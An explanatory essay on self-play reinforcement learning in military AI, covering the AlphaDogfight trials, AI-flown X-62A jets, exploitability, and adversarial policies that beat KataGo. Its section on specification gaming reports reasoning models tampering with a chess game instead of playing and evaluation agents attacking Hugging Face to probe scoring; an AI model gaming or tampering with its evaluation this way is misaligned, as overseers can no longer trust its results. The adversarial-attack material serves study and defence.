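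Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a program trains against earlier versions of itself. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) used self-play to train programs for simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between fighter aircraft.

The simulator gives the program the state of the fight, such as where both aircraft are and how fast they are flying. The program responds with settings for the stick, rudder and throttle, the simulator works out what happens next, and the cycle repeats until the fight ends. The designers attach a reward to events, for example 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected total:

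J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and T is the last step of the fight. The formula doesn't refer to how people fly, so a manoeuvre earns no extra reward for being in the Air Force syllabus.

To discover what earns points, the program has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions other than those that have scored best so far. A toy example shows how a rare action can become the most common. Suppose a program starts with the habits of a human pilot. It manoeuvres to get behind its opponent in 90 per cent of fights, climbs away in 9 per cent and shoots head-on in 1 per cent. These tactics earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 points on average. After each round of fights, the training rule multiplies each tactic's probability by e raised to its average score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

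| Tactic | Average score | At the start | After 15 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get behind the opponent | 0.5 | 90% | 49.4% | 1.1% |
| Climb away | 0.4 | 9% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |
| Shoot head-on | 0.8 | 1% | 49.5% | 98.9% |

The head-on shot catches up after 15 rounds and has almost entirely replaced the others after 30. If it had started at exactly zero, it would have stayed there, because any multiple of zero is zero. Human training can have the same effect, because pilots whose instructors never let them try a shot don't find out how well it works.

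Real training adjusts the numbers in a neural network instead of three probabilities, and the average scores keep shifting because the opponents improve too. APL's software keeps a repository of frozen earlier versions of the program. The newest version fights opponents from this repository, and the software usually picks those with higher Elo ratings, the skill estimates used in chess, more often. Once the newest version wins often enough, the software adds a frozen copy of it to the repository and training continues. The variety of opponents keeps the program from learning tricks that beat only one of them. No human pilot takes part in this cycle, so the tactics that survive are those that beat earlier programs.

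A fight's result comes only at the end, which makes it hard to learn which of the thousands of small movements before it helped or hurt. Designers can add points along the way, for example for getting behind the opponent, which engineers call reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages behaviour nobody intended. They say it also limits how good the final policy can be, because the developer has already prescribed part of the solution. APL preferred to start its programs on easier tasks and move them step by step towards the full fight. Rewarding a machine for flying in ways its commander finds familiar may therefore make it weaker without ensuring that it flies that way.

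Such training had led programs for board and card games to play very differently from humans years earlier. *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, by the defence analyst Scharre (2023), describes a move by the Go program AlphaGo that so stunned the champion Lee Sedol that he left the room. AlphaGo had estimated, from 30 million moves by human experts, that the odds of a human playing it were 1 in 10,000. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the size of the pot.

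### The AlphaDogfight trials

The best-documented military case is a contest that DARPA ran from 2019 to 2020. Eight teams, including a large defence contractor, small companies and a university institute, had less than a year to build programs to fly a simulated F-16 in a one-on-one gun fight. The programs first fought APL's programs and later each other. In the final, from 18 to 20 August 2020, the top four competed in a knockout round, and the winner fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, known by his call sign, Banger.

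The winner was Falco, a program by the small company Heron Systems. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Heron trained Falco for about five weeks in billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other programs. The programs differed in what they earned points for, how they controlled the aircraft and how their networks were built. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credited the league with making Falco robust enough to beat any opponent it met.

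The program Falco beat the pilot Banger 5–0 in a set of five dogfights, according to both DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and DeMay and colleagues. Scharre gives the score as 15–0. That figure probably comes from counting shots, since a Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger.

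Many of Falco's attacks came from the front, as the two aircraft raced towards each other. The U.S. Air Force forbids its pilots to practise this. Its training rules manual, *AFMAN11-214* (2022), requires attackers to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect once they are within 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, so 0 degrees is directly behind it and 180 degrees is nose to nose. The manual also requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in ordinary daytime practice. These limits are meant to prevent collisions and would not apply in a real fight.

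The Navy commander explains that few pilots would try the shot even then, because at the closing speeds of a head-on pass the gun is in range for about three seconds. In that time the pilot has to aim, judge the shot and fire while avoiding the other aircraft. Falco could do this repeatedly. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, told Aviation Week that both aircraft were breaking the training limits "routinely", so Banger adapted to some degree. Banger still thought his training had left habits the program could exploit, including discomfort at flying where he might hit something.

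It is harder to say how much of the 5–0 result was due to surprise. The simulation gave Falco exact information about both aircraft at all times. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a hard turn, which may have helped him. The aircraft had no guns and did damage by keeping the opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide. The cone was about 50 feet across at the far end, roughly the length of an F-16. This rewarded holding the nose steady, and Bell said that Heron had built Falco to fly smoothly for that reason.

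Falco also beat Lockheed Martin's program by 16 kills to 4 in the contest's final. That program had no safety training, and Bell attributes Falco's win to better aim. In many passes both programs pointed at each other and did damage, but Falco kept its opponent in the cone for fractions of a second longer. Banger knew about the head-on attacks by the fifth fight and changed tactics by taking the fight down to the minimum altitude. He lasted longer but still lost. A good part of Falco's advantage therefore seems to have been precision, which would have worked even on an enemy who expected the attack.

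The trial is good evidence that free optimisation finds tactics outside human practice, but weaker evidence that surprise wins fights. It also shows less than it seems to about how often Falco would win. A program that beat such pilots only 55 per cent of the time would still win five fights in a row about one time in 20, and Falco's five fights were all against the same pilot under the same rules.

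### Why the owners are surprised too

Falco's opponent and Falco's owners learned what a dogfight looks like from much the same sources. Suppose an enemy pilot and a friendly commander both rely on the training manual and give a head-on shot a 1 per cent probability, but the program takes it 99 per cent of the time. On the squared-error measure of unpredictability, both forecasts have an average error of 0.97, compared with about 0.01 for someone who knew the program's real odds. Both sides are equally wrong because a tactic that is new to military doctrine surprises everyone who relies on that doctrine.

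But commanders can test a program as well as rely on doctrine. The contest rules did not let the programs learn during the final, so Heron could have run the final version of Falco in simulation beforehand and counted its head-on shots. An enemy without a copy cannot do that. A policy that has stopped learning is somewhat like the secret key that lets a commander compute a drone's route, except that the commander learns the machine's habits from samples, not its exact moves. The supposed dilemma is weakest here, because testing can reduce the owners' surprise without reducing the enemy's, at least until the first battle.

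A commander can expect to learn from testing how the machine usually fights, but much less about its rare behaviour. If its policy does something strange in one fight out of 10,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not happen even once in 10,000 test fights. This figure holds only if the test opponents behave like the real enemy, who has every reason to behave differently.

Other pilots also need to know what the machine will do. A human wingman who has spent years keeping 500 feet from every other aircraft will expect the same from a machine flying alongside. Banger imagined an automated wingman that could predict what he was going to do with 98 or 99 per cent probability. That would help the machine stay out of his way, but he would still not know where it was about to go. To fly safely in formation, the pilot and the machine must be able to predict each other, and training a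 program to win one-against-one fights does not prepare either of them to do so.

### Real aircraft and real sensors

Javorsek warned in 2020 that the result came with many caveats. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he told Fortune (2020). The Air Force has since moved the work into real jets. AI software first flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and flew it in a dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023. Ryan Hefron, who then ran the DARPA programme, said after the first flights that there had been no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* reports that the safety pilots aboard never had to take control in the dogfight. By May 2024 some versions were beating human pilots in the air, according to Fortune (2024).

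Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and names combat beyond visual range as the next step. That is harder for a policy trained by self-play, because neither side sees the other directly and each must rely on its sensors.

*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes tests from April 2026 that the Air Force revealed in August. Over eight flights, AI software on the X-62A made 27 intercepts of airborne targets using data from an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds aircraft by their heat. Falco had received perfect information from its simulator, so intercepts with a real sensor answer one of the strongest objections to the 2020 result. Intercepting a target is still a smaller task than beating an opponent who is trying to win.

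In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a regular-fleet F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot on board who could switch between human and AI control. The agency plans to use these aircraft to test several AI agents in the air and to prepare for pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. Its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war. The same month, a US Air Force combat drone launched a real AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, for the first time (Udinmwen, 2026, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*).

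These tests show that flying skills learned in a simulator carry over to real aircraft better than sceptics had reason to expect in 2020. Evidence that the skills produce surprising tactics has grown less, because a successful intercept may follow a path that any instructor would have chosen and an enemy would have expected.

### Battle plans that a commander can read first

Software that proposes plans surprises its owners earlier, before a plan is carried out. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe decision-support systems that combine intelligence into a picture of the situation, then generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action for a human commander to choose from. If the software suggests something nobody on the staff had thought of, the staff see it hours or days before the enemy encounters it in the field.

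This surprises the enemy without surprising the commander about as well as a shared key does, and it allows options that nobody had listed. It depends on the staff's ability to judge what they read. At an Air Force conference in September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described an experiment in which AI tools produced more courses of action than human planners, and much faster, though not all of the plans were viable. Checking them takes time, which reduces the speed advantage. Wood and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends.

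Commanders can also be too quick to reject strange plans. AlphaGo's famous move looked strange to lifelong experts. Staff officers who reject every plan that looks strange will discard the bad ones along with the ones the enemy would not have foreseen, leaving only plans that follow human doctrine. The convoy commander who orders a new draw whenever "north" comes up makes a similar mistake. To surprise the enemy with the software's plans, a commander sometimes has to approve one whose merits are hard to see, perhaps after testing it in a war game against officers who have not read it.

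An autonomous aircraft in a dogfight acts too quickly for people to check each move first. Falco made about ten control decisions each second. If there is a way to trust such a machine, it can't depend on knowing its moves in advance.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for trust of this kind in a series of essays in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises* he observes that anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would play at least as well as that player, so being unable to predict the moves is part of facing a superior opponent. *Belief in Intelligence* argues that someone who cannot foresee a single move by the champion Garry Kasparov still knows that the final position will be a win for Kasparov.

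Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a random move generator. The generator picks each move with the same probability that an observer's best forecast gives to Kasparov playing it. The observer is equally unsure of the next move in both cases, but expects Kasparov to win and the generator to lose, because the observer knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at chess.

A commander could say the same of Falco. Nobody needs to know whether it will turn left or right if it reliably shoots down the enemy, and commanders already treat human subordinates this way under the doctrine of commander's intent. This reply is sound but incomplete, and it makes the complaint that nobody can interpret a neural network much weaker.

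Chess makes the reply look easier than it is, though. The rules state exactly what counts as a win. Next week's game will have the same board and the same pieces, and no move on the board can hurt a bystander. To rely on outcome prediction in war, a commander needs a machine whose objective matches the commander's purpose, whose skill holds up in situations it has not met before, and whose side effects are small enough to ignore. Let W be the event that the machine achieves the result its designers scored, G the event that this result is what the commander wanted, and H the event that it causes no unacceptable harm on the way. Then

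P(acceptable outcome) = P(W) × P(G given W) × P(H given W and G)

In chess the last two factors are 1, so forecasting who wins is enough. If each of the three factors is 0.95, the chance of an acceptable outcome is their product, about 86 per cent. A win rate measured in trials gives only the first factor, and only for similar conditions.

### A score that leaves something out

These systems tend to maximise whatever their designers score. AlphaGo's designers built it to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin. Scharre reports that once ahead, it played safely and often won narrowly. A half-point win in Go is as good as any other, but an army that barely wins a battle may have almost nobody left for the next one. The chess program AlphaZero became known for giving up pieces early for a later attack, and in chess the lost pieces don't matter once the game is won. A planning program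 trained to win battles could sacrifice platoons in the same way unless its score counted casualties, and its designers would have to decide how heavily to weight them.

In these examples the designers know what the score leaves out. Specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, is less visible. In a 2025 experiment, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game (*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*). Reasoning models, among them OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, often tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. Earlier language models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

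Someone who predicted only that the model would try to reach a winning position would have been right, but would not have known how it would try. When we make the same prediction about Kasparov, we also assume that he will play chess. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation calculated scores.

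How far this applies to weapons depends on what the machine can do. A policy that controls only a stick and throttle cannot rewrite its own score in flight, but it can exploit flaws in the simulator during training or learn a substitute for the real task. Falco learned to hold an opponent inside a cone because data on when to pull a trigger were too sparse to train on, and a policy that excels at this might be less skilled with a gun. Engineers would probably notice the difference on a firing range. Planning software that can open files and send messages has many more ways to earn points than its designers probably considered, and some would be hard to detect from its results.

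### Skill outside the conditions of training

Early AlphaDogfight programs struggled just to fly. Bell told Aviation Week that in the earlier trials Heron's programs had gone below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, which in a real fight could mean hitting the ground. Heron made fixing this its main concern before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger went low to try to exploit the old weakness, but Falco stayed above the limit. Engineers can fix this kind of failure once they have seen it, but a commander has to worry about failures that neither the engineers nor the test opponents have come across.

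Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain where such failures come from. A learned model is a mathematical function fitted to examples. Where the examples lie close together, its answers are usually good. Far from any example, it still produces an answer, "not knowing that it doesn't know", and the answer may be wildly wrong. Developers estimate a model's accuracy on test data set aside from the original collection and assume that later data will resemble it. Holland Michel doubted that this assumption holds on battlefields. Some methods estimate a model's uncertainty or flag unfamiliar inputs, but Stadelmann and colleagues find them resource-intensive, often missing from existing systems and unable to rule out confident mistakes.

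The researchers illustrate the problem with a changed riddle. The traditional version relies on the assumption that a surgeon must be a man, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. They describe a reasoning model that answered "mother" even when the riddle said outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. Later models may well get this one right, but the mistake is still instructive because the altered question looked almost exactly like ones the model had seen many times. A person watching it answer the usual version correctly would have had no warning that it would fail on this one.

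Errors also add up over a long task. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of inspection software that is right about 95 per cent of individual images. If one object takes 30 images to inspect, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.785

This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but in practice they often cluster. The same calculation applies to a drone that must make 30 correct decisions in a row. The mission may still succeed if the drone can recover from most mistakes, which is one reason results can be easier to predict than actions. But a high average accuracy per decision offers little reassurance when a single mistake means striking the wrong vehicle.

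The clearest record of how a strong program performs in changed conditions comes from an older one, OpenAI Five, which played the team combat game Dota 2. It won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against people on the internet, so the results of those games were easy to predict. But when the audience at an exhibition match picked a poor set of characters for it, the program kept using familiar tactics that no longer suited them. Each time the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's engineers had to modify the model by hand before it could handle them, a process they called "surgery". Scharre expects this brittleness to be a serious handicap in real combat, where there is no fixed list of what an enemy can do.

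The X-62A flights are a fair counterexample, because the software handled a real change of conditions, from simulator to aircraft, without major trouble. But the engineers knew this change was coming and prepared for it, with a pilot aboard in case they were wrong. Engineers cannot prepare in the same way for an enemy's next invention. In a war where both sides keep changing their equipment, a validity envelope drawn from tests may be out of date within weeks.

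### What happens on the way to the result

Falco's head-on attacks are also the simplest example of a side effect. The simulation did not include the 500-foot bubble that training rules place around every aircraft, so Falco faced no penalty for flying closer. The Navy commander says the program would not waste effort on self-preservation as the aircraft met. A real air force might accept a collision that destroys a cheap drone and an expensive enemy fighter. It would not accept the same risk for an F-16 with a pilot inside, or for a drone crossing the path of its own side's aircraft. The behaviour is the same in each case, but whether it is acceptable depends on factors outside the fight Falco trained for.

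Designers can add such things to the score by subtracting points for near misses or for flying over a hospital. But they have to think of each one and decide how large its penalty should be, and a penalty that is too small won't prevent the behavior. The drone that survives longest by flying beside a passenger train would keep doing so if the penalty were smaller than the gain from surviving. Predicting that the drone will reach its target doesn't tell commanders whether it will endanger the passengers.

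The condition is easiest to meet where there is little to harm. A commander who sends an uncrewed fighter against one enemy over open sea, with no friendly aircraft or airliners near, may need to know only who is likely to win. Banger had roughly this case in mind when he told Aviation Week that, with an autonomous system against "a singular adversary", he would love to see it take the head-on shot. Over a city, or in a sky full of friendly aircraft, the commander also has to know what the machine will never do to win.

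## How enemies learn to predict and exploit a machine

Owners can learn how a machine behaves in simulation before the enemy faces it, but this advantage starts to shrink with the first engagement. The enemy can exploit even a neural network that its own engineers can't interpret, because it only needs to find one situation that the machine handles badly and a way to bring that situation about.

### What a known habit costs

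Suppose a drone breaks left or right just before an interceptor reaches it, and the interceptor has to commit to one side. It hits 80 per cent of the time if it picks the correct side and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A drone that breaks each way half the time survives half of these attacks wherever the enemy aims, and no policy can guarantee more. Now suppose the drone learned its policy in training and, for reasons that nobody can find in its network, breaks left 90 per cent of the time. An enemy who always aims left hits it with probability

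0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The drone then survives 26 per cent of attacks instead of 50. The difference, 0.24, is its exploitability, the same quantity that cost the predictable convoy 8/7 of a ship. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as

δ(π) = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

Here v(π, σ) is the average result of the policy π against an opponent's policy σ, and v* is the best average that any policy can guarantee. The minimum is the average result against the most damaging opponent. A mixed strategy with the right odds has an exploitability of zero, but designers can work out those odds only for fairly simple decisions.

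The reason the drone turns left more often doesn't affect this calculation. An enemy who watches five drones and bets on the more common turn will choose left more than 99 times in 100. A weaker bias is harder to detect and less useful to the enemy. If the drone turned left 55 per cent of the time, its exploitability would be only 0.03, and the enemy would have to watch about 270 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of picking the more common turn.

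A real machine responds to far more situations than anyone can list. Even Go, a board game with simple rules, has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, so nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly. Timbers and colleagues approximate it by fixing one side's policy and treating it as part of the other side's environment. Finding the policy's weakness then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the trial and error that trained the machine can also train an opponent to beat it. In two small games where the exact exploitability is known, their neural networks recovered 86 to 97 per cent of it.

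They also warn that the number can mislead. By that measure, a chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They therefore suggest asking how much training an attacker needs before it starts winning. A commander should want to know this too, because a weakness that takes the enemy three years to find may not matter in a war that lasts one year.

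### How a weak player beat KataGo

An adversarial policy is a strategy found by searching for a particular opponent's weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The researchers had a program, the adversary, play a frozen copy of KataGo over and over. They trained it only on its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it queried the copy for KataGo's replies instead of assuming that its opponent would reply as it would itself, as a program does in ordinary self-play. The researchers could show the copy any position and see its answer, but the attack did not use the numbers inside the network. Since the adversary began by playing at random, they started it against early,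 weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. The adversary had received 0.13 per cent as much training as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. They then looked for another adversary that could beat that version.

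The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Examining more positions helped only somewhat. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

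KataGo also estimates its chance of winning as it plays. In the games it lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapsed near the end, often one move before the capture. Suppose the program's owner trusts that estimate and forecasts a win with probability 0.99, while the attacker forecasts a loss with probability 0.97. On the squared-error measure of unpredictability, the owner's average error is about 0.95 and the attacker's about 0.03. The attacker could predict the result far more accurately than the owner, even though the program was opaque to both of them.

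Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, but humans could still copy its attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from records of the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

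Skill without the ring trick achieves much less against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*. But Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The comparison is rough because Shin and the player who used the ring trick faced different versions of KataGo. Still, Shin needed a head start to win, while someone who knew the trick could give KataGo a head start and still beat it.

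Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People have since played the same strategy themselves against several more programs. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could practise on a program anyone can download and then beat a secret one.

KataGo had been public since 2019, but years of normal use by enthusiasts and professionals had not revealed these weaknesses, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited them before. A military machine could likewise have a long record of success and still have a similar weakness, because nobody had looked for it. The researchers acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attackers also had a perfect simulator, since nothing outside the board affects the game, while an enemy attacking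 a drone would have to build a rougher one.

### Repairs that stop the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. In one test, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version retrained this way. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against that version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. This further training took about half as much computing as the original attack, so the adversary's earlier training seems to have made the new attack easier to learn.

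In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The first defence, used in later versions of KataGo, was training on many more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training a new adversary and then retraining KataGo to beat it. The third was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

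| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Two different adversaries attacked the program that had been through nine rounds of repair. The one that won 81 per cent of its games took less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the program, but it won only 4 per cent once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The defences therefore made attacks take more computing without making them impossible. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. However, a real opponent changes the attack when it stops working.

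Most of the new attacks were rings again, but with a different size, shape or arrangement of stones inside. Humans find these variants no harder to deal with than the original. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, KataGo's developer explains why they are harder for the program. A ring may be large or small, it may surround a group that is safe or already lost, and it may be racing to capture a neighbour before the neighbour captures it. These details combine into an enormous number of cases. Rings rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn them all, and what it learns about one kind carries over poorly to others. Each adversary settles on one or two weak cases and leaves the rest undiscovered, so an owner who has repaired every known attack still can't tell how many weaknesses remain.

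Recent results on defense are mixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a training method that produced policies much harder to attack in a small test game. One attack in the paper exploited a habit the designers never intended, in which the agent assumed that two players who meet will pass each other clockwise. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies worlds with more than two parties, found that simple retraining did not defend well even when the victim's designers knew how many attackers to expect. It is also getting easier for both owners and enemies to find a machine's weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID that, without training an opponent, searches for situations an agent handles badly.

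### Marines, somersaults and a cardboard box

Marines have beaten a learning system without a copy of it or any computing. The fullest public account is a recollection by Phil Root of DARPA, which appears in Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* and is retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The system came from Squad X, a DARPA programme to help small units sense people approaching them. Root is a good source because Root managed Squad X, according to DARPA's biography *Philip Root*.

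PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* quotes a book passage about a test of the system. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it so that engineers could collect data on what people look like. On the seventh day, the engineers put it in the middle of a traffic circle. Any Marine who reached and touched it undetected would win. All eight who tried succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another stripped a fir tree and walked forward behind it.

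The story is a recollection of a single test, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained today on a much wider range of images might notice a moving box. The Marines' knowledge of the system matters more here than the state of the technology. They had no access to its software, but they had watched the engineers collect the training data, all of which showed people walking. From that, they could guess what the system had never seen. Its designers could have made the same guess, but they had no reason to spend a day thinking of ways to evade it, such as somersaulting.

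Whitty (2022), a Marine officer, warned in *The Battle with Data* that AI systems with too little data or tainted data are fragile and risk becoming predictable. The traffic circle is an example. A commander who had looked only at the six days of data would have expected the system to spot an approaching Marine, but the Marines could foresee that it would miss one in a box.

### Watching, capturing and stealing

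An enemy can learn about a machine by watching it fight. It can see which way drones turn under fire, which vehicles they ignore and how close they come before committing to a target. It can also run cheap experiments, such as parking dummies with different paint and nets to see which ones the drones attack. Kott and Stump (2019) noted in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that attacks meant to fool learned recognition systems work outside the laboratory, need no inside knowledge of the system and are very hard to detect. Watching is slow, however, because the enemy sees only the situations that arise, and it may lose a vehicle or a crew in each failed experiment.

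An enemy that captures the hardware avoids most of that effort. Ukrainian investigators recovered the small computer of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. If such a computer's memory survives and isn't encrypted, engineers can feed the software one picture after another and record what it would attack. They may also be able to read the numbers in the network, which Wang and colleagues did not need. With those numbers they can calculate which change to an image would most reduce the machine's confidence, instead of finding it by trial and error.

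An enemy can steal the software instead of waiting for a drone to crash. The thief may also get the maker's training data and test reports, which list the machine's known weaknesses. Copying files may leave no sign, whereas a missing drone gives its owner reason to suspect that the enemy has it. Commanders may therefore go on trusting a machine that the enemy has been studying for months.

With a working copy, an enemy can run as many trials as its computers allow. The ring attack on KataGo took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which 500 such processors could finish in four and a half days. The trials also serve a different purpose from the commander's tests. A test programme usually measures an average result against the opponents that its designers expect:

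average of v(π, σ) over the expected opponents σ

An attacker looks for the minimum of v(π, σ) over every σ it can try. The average can be excellent while the minimum is terrible, as it was for KataGo. A rare weakness may never show up in the commander's test fights, but an attacker can find it by steering each trial towards whatever hurt the machine before.

In this way, an enemy could come to know a system's weaknesses better than its commander does. This isn't inevitable, because the owner has the same software, a better simulator and every flight record, and can set a team to search for the system's weakest point. US policy already requires testing against adaptive adversaries. But the enemy has two advantages that such a team cannot fully remove. It needs to find only one weakness, while the owner has to find and fix nearly all of them. The enemy also knows which decoys, jammers and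 tactics it is about to introduce.

Shared keys and mixed strategies protect the decisions they cover even when the enemy has a copy of the machine. An attack that works in the enemy's simulator may fail outdoors, where light, dust and camera angle change from minute to minute. The copy is useful only while the owner keeps flying the same version.

### Updates that outrun their tests

An owner who suspects that the enemy has learned a machine's habits can retrain it. In Ukraine, both sides use AI-powered drones (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Equipment has a short useful life there, and the drone war changes every few months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of Russia's jet-powered drones got past Ukraine's defences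 in early summer 2026. A few months later, Ukraine's General Staff reported shooting down 77.4 per cent, so the share getting through had fallen by about half. Russia also keeps changing its drones, with 20-element antennas expected that September to help them resist jamming (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*).

These reports mostly concern hardware and are only indirect evidence about learned software. A new antenna leaves the part of the drone that recognises targets unchanged, so earlier tests of recognition still apply, but retraining the recognition network can change its output for any image. Neither army has published much about how it retests drone software after such a change.

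Suppose a drone has flown 3,000 test flights without a serious failure. If future flights resemble those, its commander can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious failure is below one in 1,000. Then engineers retrain the network to counter a new decoy. Strictly speaking, the test results apply only to the old network. Much of the drone's behaviour has probably stayed the same, but nobody knows which parts until engineers test it again. They can repeat simulated tests overnight, but live trials with real sensors and friendly vehicles take much longer and are the most likely to reveal a danger to the drone's own side.

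The commander also cannot be sure that an update has made the enemy's knowledge useless. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the strongest version of KataGo also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. An update may remove a weakness, leave it in place or add a new one.

A software experiment from October 2026 shows how quickly an attacker can adapt to a repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI agents attack and repair programs in turn. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacking agent read the repair and a later attack succeeded. The rounds were not independent, because the same agents carried on from one to the next. A drone's enemy would usually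 have to capture the new version before it could study the change. Even so, the case is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a weakness is gone.

Testing conflicts with updating when it takes longer than the enemy needs to find a new version's weakness. Suppose full testing takes 60 days and the enemy needs 40 days in the field to find the weakness. A commander who releases one fully tested version every 60 days will spend the last 20 days of each cycle flying drones that the enemy knows how to beat. Releasing every 40 days avoids this but leaves a third of the testing undone. Testing several versions in parallel would allow more frequent releases, but each version would still be based on what the enemy was doing at least two months before it reached the front.

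Kott and Stump favour machines that learn in the field from a few examples, because both sides change their tactics continuously. Learning this way would shorten the delay, but commanders would be relying on an untested policy, and the enemy could influence it. Kott and Stump also warn that some of what a machine learns from may be deliberate deception. For example, an enemy could teach drones to prefer decoys by letting them destroy cheap ones for a week.

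Engineers can reduce retesting by excluding some parts of the machine from training. For example, if a separate circuit stops a drone's fuse from arming outside a set area, earlier tests of that circuit remain valid after engineers retrain the network that steers the drone.

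## Commander's intent and fixed limits on machine initiative

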